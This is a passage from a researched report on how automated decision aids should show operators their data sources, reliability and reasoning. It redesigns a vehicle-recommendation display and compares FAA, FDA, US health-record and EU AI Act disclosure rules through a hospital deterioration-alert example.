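The confidence line is short because confidence labels in the vehicle task changed how readily participants agreed with the advice but did not improve their ability to judge it. The line gives a measured success rate because phrases such as "somewhat confident" are vague. A participant with no time to check anything else can still use it.

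The main change is putting the amounts on the map. With the present graph, participants accept more correct advice but don't reject more wrong advice. To find a fault, they have to match each symbol on the graph with one on the map. Putting both numbers beside the storm removes the need for this matching, and the results from the nuclear simulator and from Eisma and colleagues suggest this position will help. Plain numbers should be harder to misread than a shaded zone. Marking both vehicles' paths the same way should discourage participants from looking only at the recommended one.

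The graph stays open by default because it has generally made decisions faster and reduced workload in this task, and participants did no better when they could choose whether to see it. The experiment by Vogl and colleagues is a reason to start with the graph closed for a pilot who has three other tasks. The graph doesn't need an extra line for the difference between two scores, because subtracting 30 from 34 takes hardly any longer than finding and reading another number.

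The source warning has to appear automatically because an old report doesn't make a mission look difficult, so participants would have no reason to ask about it. It should be on the map because operators can miss a signal on a separate screen, as the Royal Majesty's officers did. The warning should use the time recorded by the weather station instead of assuming that the latest report is current, since false labels in the command task were worse than none. The remaining source details can appear when participants click for them, because few would need them on most missions and the army's fullest route display had no clear advantage over the simpler one with exact figures.

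With this display, a participant can see that the Recommender added no time for the storm, add the missing 14 minutes to the 30 on the graph, and find that Vehicle 2 is the better choice. The map would also reveal harmless errors, such as adding 10 minutes instead of 14. Training should include some of these errors so that participants learn to check whether an error changes the answer.

If accepting wrong advice would be especially harmful, the display could hide the recommendation until the participant has chosen a vehicle. This takes time and may lead people to reject good advice, so it would suit a few high-stakes missions better than all 200.

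Nobody has tested this combination of layers. An experiment could compare it with the existing high-transparency display on the same missions, at both the 25- and 12-second limits. The redesign would be worth adopting if participants rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice or reporting higher workload.

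## What standards and laws require operators to be told

Standards and laws in air traffic control and medicine require designers of automated aids to disclose some of the facts shown in the Recommender's redesigned display, such as missing data and the aid's chance of error. But designers can often comply by putting these facts in a manual or behind a link, where the operator may never see them.

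### The FAA's standard for its own systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the country's air traffic control. Its *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) sets out design rules for systems the agency buys or develops, such as controllers' workstations. The 2016 edition, which is still current, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and project teams can tailor it to their system.

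*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) lists the automation rules in the 2016 edition, several of which concern the source of data. An automated system should indicate when data are missing, unreliable or invalid, or when it is relying on backup data, which the Royal Majesty's console did not do. If a decision aid uses derived figures, users should be able to see or call up the original data.

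The FAA explained in the standard's 2003 edition that users need such checks to tell bad input from a fault in the automation. For example, a system that predicts conflicts between aircraft may combine two kinds of radar, so a wrong prediction could come from either radar or from the algorithm that combines them.

A decision aid should show how certain its analysis is and explain that estimate. Users should also know that false alarms are inevitable, particularly when the events it warns of are rare, and their training should cover the conditions in which the aid is unreliable. The aid should give access to its rules or algorithms, starting with a short explanation and adding detail on request.

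These are all recommendations. The firm requirements mostly concern breakdowns. The system must make failures "unambiguously obvious" and inform the user when its performance declines. An aid could therefore comply without showing its confidence, as long as it reported its failures. But it can report only the failures it detects, and the altimeter system on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 did not detect its own failure.

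Cardosi and colleagues drafted a replacement for the automation chapter. The draft would add a recommendation that automated systems be transparent to their users. It would also call for decision aids to show what information a recommendation used and whether any required information was unavailable. The FAA has not replaced the 2016 edition with this draft.

The draft also recommends that aids offer advice if it is "at least 70% reliable", but doesn't specify which cases the percentage covers. The alarm described earlier would pass if it covers all cases, but fail if it covers only those in which the alarm sounds.

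### The FDA's independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). This is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

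This is a condition for an exemption rather than a general duty to disclose. A developer can still sell software that fails the test, but the FDA then regulates it as a device. The agency's guidance on how it interprets the criteria is not binding. The FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The guidance recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the intended use, the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the software should also give the professional relevant patient information and other "knowns" and "unknowns". A missing test result would be an unknown.

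Some recommendations are much easier to review than others. If software suggests a lower dose because a patient's kidneys are working poorly, a doctor can check the kidney test and the dosing guideline and reach the same conclusion. If a model calculates a risk from 200 variables and lists the five most important, the doctor can check that those five values are correct, but cannot repeat the calculation or judge whether the variables are weighted sensibly.

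The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to do, and does not require evidence that professionals who see the explanation reject more of the wrong recommendations.

Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can review the basis for the software's advice. The same explanation could therefore be adequate at a routine appointment but inadequate in an emergency.

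### Source attributes in US health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health-record software. Hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. In January 2024, ONC published a rule that added requirements for decision-support tools, including predictive ones such as sepsis alerts (ONC, 2024).

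From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool in their certified software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and its maintenance and monitoring plans. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out" (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). A developer could therefore comply without putting any of this information beside the tool's output.

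The source attributes describe the tool's origins and the data used to train it, but include little about where the current data came from. A user could learn which patients the developer had trained a sepsis alert on, but not whether a patient's latest blood pressure reading came from a faulty cuff. The attributes also did not have to include the weight the tool gave to each input.

ONC ended the requirement with *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. ONC published the rule on October 28, 2026, and the repeal takes effect on December 28. The rule also removes the duty to apply risk management to these tools. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it dropped the attributes as planned.

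### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hospital alert, the provider would usually be a software company and the deployer the hospital.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that could affect its performance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data and include relevant information about the training data. They must describe any features that help explain the output, but the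 article does not require the provider to disclose the full analytic rule.

Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system. The system must be designed with suitable interface tools and must let these people understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and remain aware of automation bias. These measures should be proportionate to the risk and circumstances. The article does not list facts that must appear on the screen.

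Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to a hospital alert that is high-risk because it is a medical device. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changing how the Act covers medical devices, so that the two articles would no longer apply directly to those devices.

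### The requirements compared

The table uses the operator's three questions. The FDA row covers what the agency recommends for software seeking the exemption.

| Requirements | Source | Reliability | Analytic rule | To whom and in what form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA standard | Missing, invalid or backup data; access to original data | Certainty of the analysis; failures | Access to the rules used | Users, through the interface and training | 2016 edition current |
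| FDA guidance | Required inputs; missing patient data | Validation results | Plain-language account of the logic | Health professionals, in the software or its labelling | Version of January 29, 2026 current |
| US source attributes | Developer, funder and training data | Validation and performance | Purpose, output and some inputs | Users, on screen or through a link | Repeal takes effect December 28 |
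| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Input specifications and training data, where appropriate | Accuracy and known limits | Help with interpreting the output | Deployers, in instructions; overseers, through the system's design | Not yet applied to medical devices |

### A hospital deterioration alert

Suppose a hospital uses an alert system that estimates each patient's chance of becoming critically ill in the next 12 hours. The estimate is based on heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The system warns a nurse that a patient is at high risk, but it has treated a lactate result from a 14-hour-old sample as current.

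The nurse would benefit from knowing the age of the lactate result (source), how often such alerts are right on this ward (reliability), and which readings raised the score (analytic rule).

In the United States, the FDA would probably treat this alert as a device, because the nurse has to act quickly. The exemption also excludes software that analyses a pattern or signal from equipment that acquires signals, so an alert that uses data from bedside monitors might not qualify. The FDA's requirements for devices would then apply to what the screen shows, instead of the independent-review test.

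A less urgent version, such as a morning list of patients who may need an extra visit, might qualify for the exemption. Under the FDA's recommendations, the list should show each patient's relevant readings and indicate missing or doubtful ones. The description of the algorithm and its validation results could stay in the labelling.

Until December 28, the nurse may also be able to open the source attributes from the health record. These would describe how the tool was trained and validated, but would not show that this patient's lactate result was old. After that date, the attributes will be available only if the developer chooses to keep supplying them or the hospital's contract requires it.

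Under the EU Act, the instructions would go to the hospital, which would have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The nurse would have to be able to interpret the alert and to disregard it. A regulator might decide that nobody can interpret the score properly without knowing how old the lactate result is, but neither article requires a display to show this.

The FAA's standard doesn't apply to hospitals. If this hospital adopted it, the screen should warn that the lactate result was unreliable, show how certain the estimate was, and offer a short explanation with more detail on request.

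So when making a decision, the nurse can be sure of seeing only the warning. Depending on the design, the nurse might also see the readings behind it and how old they are. The training data, validation results and description of the algorithm would probably be in documentation that the nurse has no time to read.

The documentation may also give a reliability figure that is of little use at the bedside. Suppose the alert flags 80 percent of patients who become critically ill and 10 percent of those who don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients on each of two wards.

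| | General ward | High-risk ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who become critically ill | 20 | 60 |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 48 |
| False alerts | 98 | 94 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 34% |

An instruction manual could correctly state that the alert is about 90 percent accurate on both wards, even though alerts are more than twice as likely to be right on the high-risk ward. Article 13 requires the provider to state which accuracy measures it used, but doesn't name the share of alerts that are right as one of them.

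### Disclosure that nobody uses

The main criticism of these rules is that a developer can comply without helping the operator make a decision. ONC accepted a version of this criticism. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the repeal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness in its proposal.

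A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some argued that the real readers of the attributes were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. This is a strong objection because a safety team could use the attributes to reject a tool trained on unsuitable patients before any nurse had to respond to it. Low use at the bedside shows that a link is a poor way to inform nurses, but the information may still be useful to others.

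The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show whether the attributes cost more than they were worth. Relying on the FDA also leaves out the many decision-support tools that fall outside its device review.

Hospitals can still demand the attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. They also need to check how a tool performs after they install it, because a label written beforehand cannot include those results. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers changed only decisions the AI had not approved, they reversed 22 of every 38, or 58 percent.

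The FDA's approach addresses part of the criticism. The agency is more likely to regulate software when a professional has too little time to review the basis for its advice. This makes sense for the deterioration alert, since a longer explanation would not give the nurse more time. But the protection for patients is only as good as the FDA's checks, and the nurse still has to decide whether this particular alert is right.

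Because of Article 14, a provider cannot comply with the EU AI Act simply by supplying a manual. The article's duty concerning automation bias may have a limited effect. Judging by Skitka's training experiment, making a nurse aware of the bias might help the nurse reject false alerts, but probably not notice a patient the system never flagged.

The FAA's standard calls for more on-screen information than the other rules do, and it also requires tests of new systems. Before the agency introduces an automated system, representative users must try it in realistic conditions to make sure it does not harm their performance or increase their workload. Testers must also examine how the system behaves when the automation fails. These are "shall" requirements, unlike the recommendations on confidence and reasoning. They do not set a minimum share of wrong advice that users must catch, but a hospital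 could set one and check it by testing its alert with old lactate results and counting how many nurses notice.
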